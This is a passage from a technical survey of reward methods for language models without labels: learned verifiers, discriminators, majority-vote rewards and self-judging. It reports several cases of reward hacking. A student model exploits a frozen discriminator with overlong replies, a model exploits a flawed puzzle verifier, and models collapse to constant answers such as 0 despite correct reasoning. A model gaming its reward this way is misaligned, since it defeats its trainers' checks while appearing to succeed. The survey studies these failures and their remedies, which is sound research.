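In *RL Tango* (2025), the discriminator is a language model that writes out its verdict and is also trained by reinforcement learning. This verifier reads a mathematical solution, marks each step correct or incorrect, and ends with an overall judgement. It receives a reward when that judgement is right, as determined by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference answer, and a smaller reward for using the right format. The training uses no labels for individual steps.

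The generator receives an advantage that mixes two signals:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}.$$

$A_{\text{answer}}$ comes from the reference answer and $A_{\text{steps}}$ from the verifier's marks. In the GRPO version, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001, so the verifier influences early exploration but has little weight later, when the generator might have learned to exploit it. The verifier trains alone for 40 steps, then gets one update for every three generator updates.

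Without reweighting, the verifier quickly collapsed to labeling every solution incorrect, which was usually right because the generator got most problems wrong at first. The remedy weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of how often each kind occurs. If 90 solutions in 100 are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, so the wrong solutions have three times the total influence of the correct ones instead of nine.

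A contradiction detector trained alongside the model would have the same problem in reverse. If training succeeded and only 2 per cent of replies contained a contradiction, a detector that labelled every reply "consistent" would be right 98 per cent of the time. But it would no longer penalise contradictions, so they could return.

With the correction, joint training worked well. A 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 46.1 per cent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0 per cent after GRPO with the reference answers alone. It reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 60 generator steps instead of 200, though the verifier adds computation to each step. The verifier also became fairly good at locating errors. It scored 43.9 on a benchmark of labelled solution steps, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family scored 32.6.

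### Imitating a stronger model

Microsoft researchers Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) revived the pure imitation game with large models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written replies. The discriminator starts as a copy of the small model with an added output for a score. It learns from pairs in which GPT-5-Chat's reply always counts as better than the small model's, and the small model learns by GRPO to raise the scores of its own replies.

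To test the value of retraining, the researchers trained another student against a frozen discriminator, which had learned from the same kind of pairs before reinforcement learning began. After about 300 steps, this student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329. The student whose discriminator was retrained showed no such failure over thousands of steps.

The discriminators' training data probably explains the difference. After imitating the teacher, students write replies of about the teacher's length, so the frozen discriminator had probably been trained on few very long ones and had to extrapolate when scoring them. A retrained discriminator is trained on the long replies as soon as they appear, labelled as the student's work, and learns to give them lower scores.

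Replies still became somewhat longer. On the main test, those of the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards. Its quality score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. GPT-4o may favour longer replies, and Chi and colleagues used this score to choose among saved versions of each model whose replies were of acceptable length. Human judges also preferred the new students to both the original models and models trained by plain imitation, with a win rate above 50 per cent in almost all comparisons.

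The two models had to be evenly matched, as in the early dialogue work. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the full method scored 50.8. Skipping the discriminator's preliminary training lowered the score to 49.0, about the same as plain imitation at 49.2, because the discriminator's feedback was too uninformative. Skipping the student's preliminary training lowered it to 49.7, because the discriminator could too easily tell the two sources apart. Doubling the size of the discriminator did not help.

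A small simulation also suggests that the loss of variety found in 2018 still occurs. The teacher's outputs formed several clusters, and the student was too simple to reproduce them all. Plain imitation spread the student's probability over every cluster, while adversarial training concentrated it on the ones the student could reproduce. Chi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it may be one for a small model, but it is a disadvantage for a chatbot that should offer many different answers.

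### Correct, and in a human way

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a retrained discriminator with a test of correctness. The reward for output $y$ is

$$R(y) = V(y)\,D(y),$$

where $V$ is the verifier's reward (for computer programs, 1 if the output passes its tests and 0 otherwise) and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output is human work. Because $D$ matters only when an output passes, the discriminator needs to train only on passing outputs.

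As in a GAN, patterns that are more common in generated outputs than in human ones get low scores. Suppose human programmers fix 80 per cent of bugs with a small edit and 20 per cent by rewriting the function, while the generator does the reverse. With an ideal discriminator, small edits that pass the tests then receive four times the reward of rewrites that pass.

On real bugs, this training raised the share of working fixes from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits close to human size. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole functions despite instructions not to. In story writing, a judging model preferred the generated story to a human one 22 per cent of the time with this method, up from 2 per cent. A different judge supplied the reward during training.

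The most relevant test used a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier. A model trained on the verifier alone ended up exploiting the flaw. With the discriminator included, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent and reward hacking was minimal, because solutions that exploited the flaw did not look like the demonstrations.

This suggests that a discriminator could penalise evasive answers, which a contradiction detector cannot do. Suppose 2 per cent of hotel receptionists' replies say that breakfast times can vary, compared with 76 per cent of replies from a chatbot trained against a detector. An ideal discriminator would give this evasive reply a score of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.76), or about 0.03. Multiplying the detector's score by this number would remove nearly all of the reward for evasion. Contradictions that neither the detector nor the discriminator recognises would remain.

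A discriminator that reads raw text may rely on length or formatting, so Damani and colleagues show it only selected features. For stories, it sees short descriptions of the plot and style, and for bug fixes, it sees the code without the model's reasoning. For a consistency reward, a list of the claims in each reply might serve the same purpose.

### Separating retraining from outside labels

Cooper's results owe at least as much to the answer key as to retraining. Math-Verify, a fixed rule with access to the same reference answers, did not cause a collapse, and the retrained discriminator beat it by only half a percentage point with either generator. Retraining thus mostly repaired the damage caused by having a fallible learned model score the generator's answers against the key. Where a reliable rule exists, using it directly is simpler and nearly as good.

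The frozen discriminator in Cooper also read the reference answer with every solution, but the generator still exploited it. Giving a learned discriminator the correct answer is therefore not enough if the discriminator never adapts. *RL Tango* found a similar problem in a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. A generator trained with a frozen verifier ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier. Both generators received correct labels for their final answers, but the frozen verifier's mistaken marks held the first one back early in training.

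Chi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of retraining, because both of their runs labelled replies in the same way, by whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Retraining stopped the student from exploiting the discriminator through length. The discriminator still had no way to recognise a false statement, except to the extent that the teacher makes fewer of them than the student.

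A discriminator that separates human from generated text could in principle learn to notice contradictions, since human writers probably contradict themselves less than a weak chatbot does. Damani and colleagues tried the equivalent for computer programs by removing the tests from the reward and keeping the retrained discriminator. The edits stayed small, but the share of working fixes did not rise. Style is visible on the surface, so it is easier to learn from examples than correctness, which has to be worked out. Song and colleagues also retrained their naturalness reward, and by itself it did little to reduce contradictions.

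A discriminator can also retrain on its own confident labels, as in the cooperative system of Wu and colleagues. Their discriminator improved on human-labelled benchmarks, a better result than the theory alone would suggest. However, every round also included the original training data, and the generator learned by imitating accepted samples rather than by policy gradient. The generator was therefore under much less pressure to exploit the discriminator's errors than it would be in a reinforcement-learning loop.

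For contradictions, three runs with the same starting detector would separate the effect of retraining on new replies from the effect of human labels. The first would keep the detector frozen, the second would retrain it on its own labels for the generator's new replies, and the third would retrain it on human labels for the same replies. If the second run did no better than the first, any improvement in the third would be due to the human labels.

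## Experiments with majority-vote rewards

A majority vote is a simple contradiction detector that compares only short final answers, which a program can match exactly. Suppose we ask a model eight times how many handshakes take place if nine people all shake hands with one another. Five samples give 36, two give 72 and one gives 81. Each 36 contradicts three other samples, each 72 contradicts six, and the 81 contradicts seven. The vote rewards the answer with the fewest contradictions, so it penalises a sample for disagreeing with the model's other answers.

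Such a vote misses some contradictions. It doesn't compare answers to different questions, and it doesn't read the reasoning that leads to an answer.

In theory, a majority-vote reward trains the model to always give its most common answer, but the theory covers only one question at a time. Experiments can show what happens when a model trains on many questions at once.

### Training on the test questions

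Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on unlabelled test questions. They took each majority vote over 64 samples and used 32 of those samples for the GRPO update. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of four benchmarks. Three of these contain mathematics problems. AIME 2024 and AMC come from American school competitions, and MATH-500 is easier on the whole. The fourth, GPQA-Diamond, has multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

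| Accuracy before and after (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large. Zuo and colleagues emphasise a relative improvement of 211 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME. That test has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving about four to about twelve. They tried six other models, and every mathematics score rose except Mistral-Nemo's on AIME, which fell from 0.8 per cent to zero.

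The science questions improved much less. One likely reason is that they have only four options, so wrong answers are split among just three, and one of these can easily get more votes than the correct option. When a problem can have any number as its answer, wrong answers tend to scatter, so a correct answer with 20 per cent of the samples can still win the vote.

Training did more than teach the models to give their original majority answer every time. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the accuracy of both the majority vote and single samples rose, so later labels were more accurate than earlier ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks whose questions it had not trained on, which is hard to explain if training on a question only makes the model's answers to that question more consistent.

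### A longer run and a collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on ordinary training sets, which are much larger than a test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, or 17,398 harder competition problems from the DAPO collection. Each update used 32 samples for each of 16 problems. In a second set of runs, they rewarded the model for matching the true answers. The oracle was accuracy on three competitions that the model had not trained on.

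At first the runs without labels improved about as fast as the runs with them. On MATH and the older AIME problems, they reached about the same peak, roughly double the accuracy of the original model. On DAPO, accuracy without labels peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy with labels kept improving. The best result without labels was about 75 per cent of the final result with them. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data eventually caused a similar fall.

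Accuracy dropped as the training reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped, which suggested reward hacking. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found that after 1,200 updates the model answered every problem with a few unrelated tokens followed by the number 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and the answer 1. The correct answer is 8, but all the samples earned the full reward because they gave the same answer.

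The collapse proposition describes a model converging on one answer to a single question. Giving the same answer to *every* question is a stronger failure and is easier for a network to learn, because the same behaviour maximises the reward even on problems it has never seen.

That may explain why training on a small test is safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's samples again came to agree on nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model quickly reaches full agreement on so few problems, after which the reward no longer changes it. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can remove that disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

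### Stopping early and choosing easier questions

The simplest remedy was to stop training before accuracy declined. Accuracy peaked at about the same update on each of the held-out competitions, so a small labelled set was enough to choose the stopping point. Shafayat and colleagues used 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems. This requires far less labelling than the whole collection would, but it makes the method depend on known answers again.

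Choosing easier problems helped more. They kept only the third of DAPO problems that were easiest for the original model, judging ease either by checking the model's answers or, without labels, by measuring how strongly its samples agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Training on the same easy problems also prevented collapse in a second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which had collapsed on the full set.

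The reward on the easy problems soon settled at about 0.9, which left little disagreement between samples for training to remove. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model didn't learn to exploit the vote because this signal was weak, but they accept that longer training might still cause a collapse.

### The right reasoning and the answer 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates.

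At update 846, one problem was to find how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Another problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant $k$. The model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ but also gave 0 as its final answer. Both responses received the full reward.

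The model could still solve these problems. Training had changed only the part of the output that the vote compares. Rewarding agreement between samples had therefore produced a contradiction within every sample, between the reasoning and the answer. The checker in *CLARITY* compares the two and is designed to penalise such contradictions. However, that check alone would still accept a response whose reasoning also led to 0.

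The failure was common in these experiments. Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 problems at a time and found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved reliably when rewarded by majority vote. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, got worse while its reward rose.

Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to benefit from majority-vote training by preparing it first. They took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, continued its original training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced clear gains on other benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work, even after training on the mathematical text. They conclude that a model needs reasoning that supports its answers before majority-vote training begins.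 The sucrose example suggests that this does not ensure that the reasoning will still support the answers later.

### Taking the vote from somewhere else

In all these runs, the label comes from the same samples that the reward changes. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to weaken that connection.

In one version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each problem without changing its meaning. The generator answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. If an odd phrase in the original causes most samples to be wrong, the rephrased problem may still produce the correct label.

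The other version takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the generator that changes slowly. After each update, the teacher's parameters move a small distance towards the generator's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If the generator changed abruptly and then stopped changing, the teacher would move halfway to the new generator in about 69 updates at $\alpha = 0.99$ and about 6,900 at $\alpha = 0.9999$. A generator that starts answering 0 to everything gets no reward for it, because the slowly updated teacher still votes for the earlier answers.

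Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 14,100 problems from DAPO and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

| Source of the label | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 71.2% | 39.2% |
| Vote on the same question | 78.6% | 73.4% | 42.8% |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 78.4% | 73.8% | 46.0% |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.6% | 77.8% | 49.8% |
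| Teacher's vote on the rephrased question | 81.6% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 83.6% | 49.4% |

The slow teacher prevented collapse more reliably than rephrasing. On a validation set, ordinary majority voting collapsed whether the training problems came from MATH or DAPO. Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO, while the slow teacher kept it stable on both.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that MATH problems are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rephrasing can also fail for a more basic reason. It can expose answers that depend on the wording, but not answers that ignore the question. A model that answers 0 to every problem also answers 0 to every rephrased problem, so it still earns the full reward.

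Label accuracy followed a similar pattern. With ordinary voting, it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. In one example, the collapsed model correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave the answer as 0, just as Rahman and colleagues observed. With the slow teacher, label accuracy rose steadily. With a teacher that never changed, it stayed flat, and Qwen3-8B-Base finished at 78.0 per cent on MATH-500 instead of 80.6.

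Shafayat and colleagues had also tested fixed labels, using the original model's majority answers, collected before training and never updated. Training was stable, and the model was about as accurate as it had been with a live vote. Fixed labels remove the feedback that causes the collapse, but they also don't benefit from any later improvement in the vote.

Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4 per cent on MATH-500 but only 27.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. Training with ordinary majority voting raised the GSM8K score to about 90 per cent. Since the model could already solve harder problems, it probably lost most of the GSM8K marks for a reason other than difficulty, such as not stating its answer in the expected form. Part of the gain from voting may come from learning that form.

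### Filtering problems that the model writes

In some systems, the model both writes and solves its own training problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to keep such a system stable. One is to filter the problems before training on them, and the other is to reward the solver for correct answers instead of agreement.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if both runs finished without an error and gave the same output. The agreement reward for a prediction was the share of the 16 samples that matched it, rather than a strict majority vote. A second task used a tiny arithmetic language, invented for the experiment, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number.

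| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | yes | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | yes | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | no | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | no | below 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter, rewarding the solver for agreement worked almost as well as rewarding it for correct outputs. Without the filter, Python training failed under both rewards. Under the agreement reward, the solver's average reward approached 1 within about 200 updates while its accuracy on the same problems approached zero. Training with the correct-output reward failed because many programs had no stable output to predict. For example, a program that prints an unordered set can give a different result each time it runs.

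Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tried is sufficient without it. The second conclusion does not extend to every reward in the small language, where only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. A solver rewarded for correct values stayed near its starting accuracy without any filter, because the language itself rules out ambiguous results.

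The first half also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. DAPO problems all have definite answers, so they would pass this kind of filter, yet majority voting still collapsed on them. By the end of the filtered Python runs, fewer than 1 per cent of new problems were entering the training set, so the model was mostly repeating old ones. That may have protected it in the same way that a 30-problem test did. The filter also depends on running the programs, which brings in evidence from outside the model, although it doesn't give the solver the correct output.

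When the filter let through 5 per cent of the invalid programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but the main score, accuracy on the validation problems, stayed at about 67 per cent. Validation accuracy was still 65 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but below 1 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. In another run, Pu and colleagues introduced the 5 per cent leak only after 150 updates, and accuracy at update 500 was 48 per cent, against 69 per cent with a strict filter. Oddly, the later leak did more harm, so single runs may vary too much to locate the threshold precisely.

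### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) makes the best case for majority-vote rewards. It starts from Zuo and colleagues' finding that training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote among 64 samples from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on MATH-500. The theory of a single question can't explain this rise, because if training only strengthened answers that were already leading, wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

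They attribute this to the way each update sums gradients from many questions and applies the result to shared parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

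Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues compare the vote's update with the update that true answers would give, and measure the part that points in a different direction. Its size relative to the true update is $R$, where

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the true gradient for one question. The numbers $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the errors and the true gradients, respectively, share a direction across questions. A value of 0 means the directions for different questions are unrelated.

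For example, suppose 30 per cent of the votes are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.48 with 16 questions per batch, 0.22 with 256 and 0.06 with 4,096. $R$ falls because the errors largely cancel while the true gradients accumulate. If the errors share a direction as strongly as the true gradients do, $R$ never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

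### Measuring the errors

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradients of individual responses from five Qwen and Llama models and combined them into updates under different rewards. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, two updates that both used true answers but came from different questions had a cosine of 0.61, and an update from votes and one from true answers had a cosine of 0.60. After they corrected for the choice of questions, the cosine between updates from votes and from true answers was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

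Tests with artificial errors confirmed that the pattern of reward errors matters more than their number. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing 20 per cent of the true rewards at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share, but targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, reduced it to 0.29. When about 30 per cent of rewards were targeted this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

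Experiments by Rahman and colleagues independently support this. They replaced the true answers to some training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. Qwen models retained their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong, so wrong labels of the kind a vote produces are not enough to ruin training.

The gradient comparison is limited to questions on which the model got some samples right and some wrong, which were 164 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. It leaves out the hardest questions, on which every sample is wrong. On those questions, rewarding true answers produces no gradient to compare with, while a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer and cannot directly help.

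Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, for 20 updates each time, rewarding agreement with the majority vote in one run and with the true answers in the other. On MATH-500, single-sample accuracy rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with true answers. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, and after training with votes it was correct on 13 of them. That is about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model was not trained on those problems, so the changes support the idea that improvements on one question carry over to others through shared parameters.

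Nevertheless, rewards based on majority votes raised the accuracy of the vote among 64 samples only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while rewards based on true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would over the nine updates that Wilson and colleagues examined together, and even a small shared component can have a large effect over hundreds of updates.

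### Reconciling the gains with the collapses

The length of training explains much of the apparent conflict. Twenty updates of 256 questions cover about 5,000 questions, while the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues peaked later, after 6,400 to 9,600 questions and at least 400 updates. There were warning signs even within 20 updates. The share of answers that a program could read fell from 84 to 75 per cent between updates 8 and 20, and the randomness of the model's output began to rise sharply after update 15. In the longer experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the same model gained only 2 points on MATH-500 when trained on majority votes, compared with 12 when trained on true answers.

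Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training returns repeatedly to the same questions, but this can't fully explain the fall in accuracy. A full pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 updates at 16 problems each, and accuracy had begun to fall well before then. Small batches may have contributed. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared part of the true gradients outweighs the rest only in batches of more than roughly 40 or 50 questions, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. But larger batches don't prevent collapse, since training also collapsed for Rahman and colleagues with batches of 64 and for Zhang and colleagues with batches of 128.

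The constant answer fits the theory of shared errors better. Early in training, a wrong majority on a chemistry problem has little in common with a wrong majority on a geometry problem, so their effects tend to cancel. Once 0 wins the vote on several unrelated problems, those labels all push the model towards answering 0, and adding more questions to the batch no longer helps. The same reward can therefore produce both the early gains and the later collapse, as the errors change from unrelated to shared. No one has yet measured the gradients through a collapse to confirm this.

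Difficult questions probably bring that point closer. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. If the model can't reliably reach agreement by solving the problems, giving the same answer to every question becomes a relatively better way to earn the reward. This is consistent with the success of the easiest third and with training collapsing earlier on DAPO than on MATH. The AIME results show that low initial accuracy doesn't by itself lead to collapse, as long as the correct answer is still the most common one.

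The choice of model matters too, but the evidence is less consistent. Rahman and colleagues found that training with majority votes made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse at mathematics, whereas Zuo and colleagues raised its score on MATH-500 from 43.9 to 61.6 per cent by training on the test itself. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 39.2 to 46.8 per cent with votes on MATH training problems, almost the same as with true answers. A weaker model may improve for a shorter time before it collapses, in which case the result depends on when the researchers stop training.

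Better voting can remove only some of the errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors that occur because a small sample happens to favour the wrong answer from errors that would remain with unlimited samples. More samples reduce the first kind, but the second generally can't be identified without outside labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong, which helps when the model is unsure but not when it is consistently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with outside tools, so that a wrong answer can lose the vote even when it is the most common one.

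The collapse to a constant answer is easier to detect than an ordinary wrong majority because comparing answers across questions reveals it. If the model suddenly answers 0 to a fifth of all chemistry, geometry and algebra problems, something has gone wrong, and a program can count those answers without knowing any of the correct ones.

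## Experiments in which the model judges its own answers

A majority vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, which rules out stories, advice and most conversation. A model prompted to judge its own replies can score all of these, and it can assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. The contradiction is now between two roles of the same model, which writes an answer and then judges it wrong when asked separately. Improving the answers and making the judge more lenient both remove this contradiction and raise the reward.

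### Agreement between answering and checking

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's answers are consistent with its judgments when the same model is prompted to check an answer, acting as the validator.

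A model could get a perfect score by approving everything it writes. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes ask the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator should then reject. In other tasks the validator chooses between two texts in random order. Random guessing therefore scores 50 per cent. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and Alpaca-30B, an open model of the time, scored 60 per cent.

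The method trains Alpaca-30B without labels. The model answers questions and checks the answers, and a program discards the cases in which the answer and the check disagree. The model is then trained to imitate both the answers and the checks in the remaining cases, and the improved model produces the data for the next round. The table gives unweighted averages over six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style.

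| | Consistency | Quality of answers | Accuracy of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Most of the benefit came in the first round. In the third, consistency rose again but the answers got worse, mainly on a puzzle that asks the model to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to reach a new total. Accuracy on this puzzle fell from 62.5 to 47.5 per cent, while consistency stayed at 97 per cent. The validator checked only the arithmetic, so it would have accepted an answer that changed two numbers, which may explain how accuracy fell without any loss of consistency.

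Without the filter, the same training left consistency at 63.4 per cent, so selecting for agreement mattered. Filtering works when agreement is a sign of correctness, as on trivia questions, where the answers that passed the filter scored 10 points higher than those that failed. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency on the rewriting task rose from 61 to 82 per cent, but the quality of the text fell slightly.

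### Valid answers that people rarely give

Requiring the generator's and validator's scores to rise and fall together goes too far, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, so a good validator accepts both, but a good generator should still write the common name more often. The problem is clearest with the reward that Fu and colleagues analyse, the model's own log-probability, which always scores the more common of two correct phrases higher.

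Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction from an idealised speaker. Let $V(y)$ be the probability the speaker gives to $y$ being a valid answer, $G(y)$ the probability of saying $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $G'(y)$ the probability of saying it when asked for an incorrect one. The speaker never deliberately gives the wrong kind of answer, so

$$G(y) = V(y)\,a(y), \qquad G'(y) = (1-V(y))\,b(y).$$

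Here $a(y)$ is the average probability of choosing $y$ when the speaker believes it is valid, and $b(y)$ the average probability of choosing it when the speaker believes it is invalid. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{V(y)}{1-V(y)} = \frac{G(y)}{G'(y)}\cdot\frac{b(y)}{a(y)}.$$

If a phrase is about as common in one situation as in the other, the last factor is close to 1 and frequency cancels out. These invented probabilities show the effect for a model asked to name a noble gas.

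| Answer | $G$ | $G'$ | $G/G'$ | Implied $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium (valid) | 0.30 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Oganesson (valid) | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Hydrogen (invalid) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The raw probability $G$ ranks hydrogen above oganesson, but the ratio ranks the two valid answers equally and well above the invalid one.

The training method, FLORA, takes two answers to the same prompt whose validator scores differ clearly and applies the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\log(G/G')$ as each answer's score. A version that needs less compute replaces $G'$ with the probability of the answer without any prompt. FLORA also includes ordinary training on some labelled examples, so it uses some outside information.

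The measure was how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For Gemma-2-9b on instruction-following tasks, this happened 57.5 per cent of the time with raw probabilities, little better than guessing. The correction that needs less compute raised the figure to 81.0 per cent before any training, so much of the apparent inconsistency was only a difference in frequency. On Python problems, FLORA raised the corrected figure for Gemma-4-31b from 72.9 to 94.2 per cent, and the correlation between the two roles' scores from 0.22 to 0.76. Without the correction in training, these results were 87.9 per cent and 0.60.

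However, the choice of correction matters. On the instruction-following tasks, training Gemma-2-9b with the version that takes less computation gave 85.1 per cent, while training with $G'$ itself gave 60.8 per cent, which is worse than no training. All these results come from ranking fixed lists of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that training improves the answer the model is most likely to write.

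Reinforcement learning on the validator's verdicts avoids the frequency problem in theory, because the KL-regularised optimum preserves the original ratio between the probabilities of two names that earn the same reward. The remaining difficulty is that the verdicts may be wrong.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own replies. The higher-scoring reply in each pair counted as preferred, and the model learned from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the preference model's score with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a gradient step directly makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The updated model then wrote and judged the replies for the next round.

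After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It had also become a better judge. This is the method's main attraction, because a better judge should give better training signals in the next round. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

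In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) used PPO, with a frozen copy of the starting model judging whether each answer was correct. The training included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. The average accuracy of FLAN-T5-Large (780 million parameters) on 12 reasoning tasks rose from 31.2 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent when it was trained on true answers. A majority vote among 40 samples from the starting model gave 35.5 per cent, so most of the gain was available without further training, although with much more computation per answer.

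Pang and colleagues attribute the gain to judging being easier than writing, but their direct evidence is weak. On a task that requires a sentence containing given words, FLAN-T5-Large wrote acceptable sentences 27 per cent of the time and judged them correctly 42 per cent of the time. But the judgement was a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right half the time. The improvement on the reasoning tasks is better evidence that the verdicts contained useful information.

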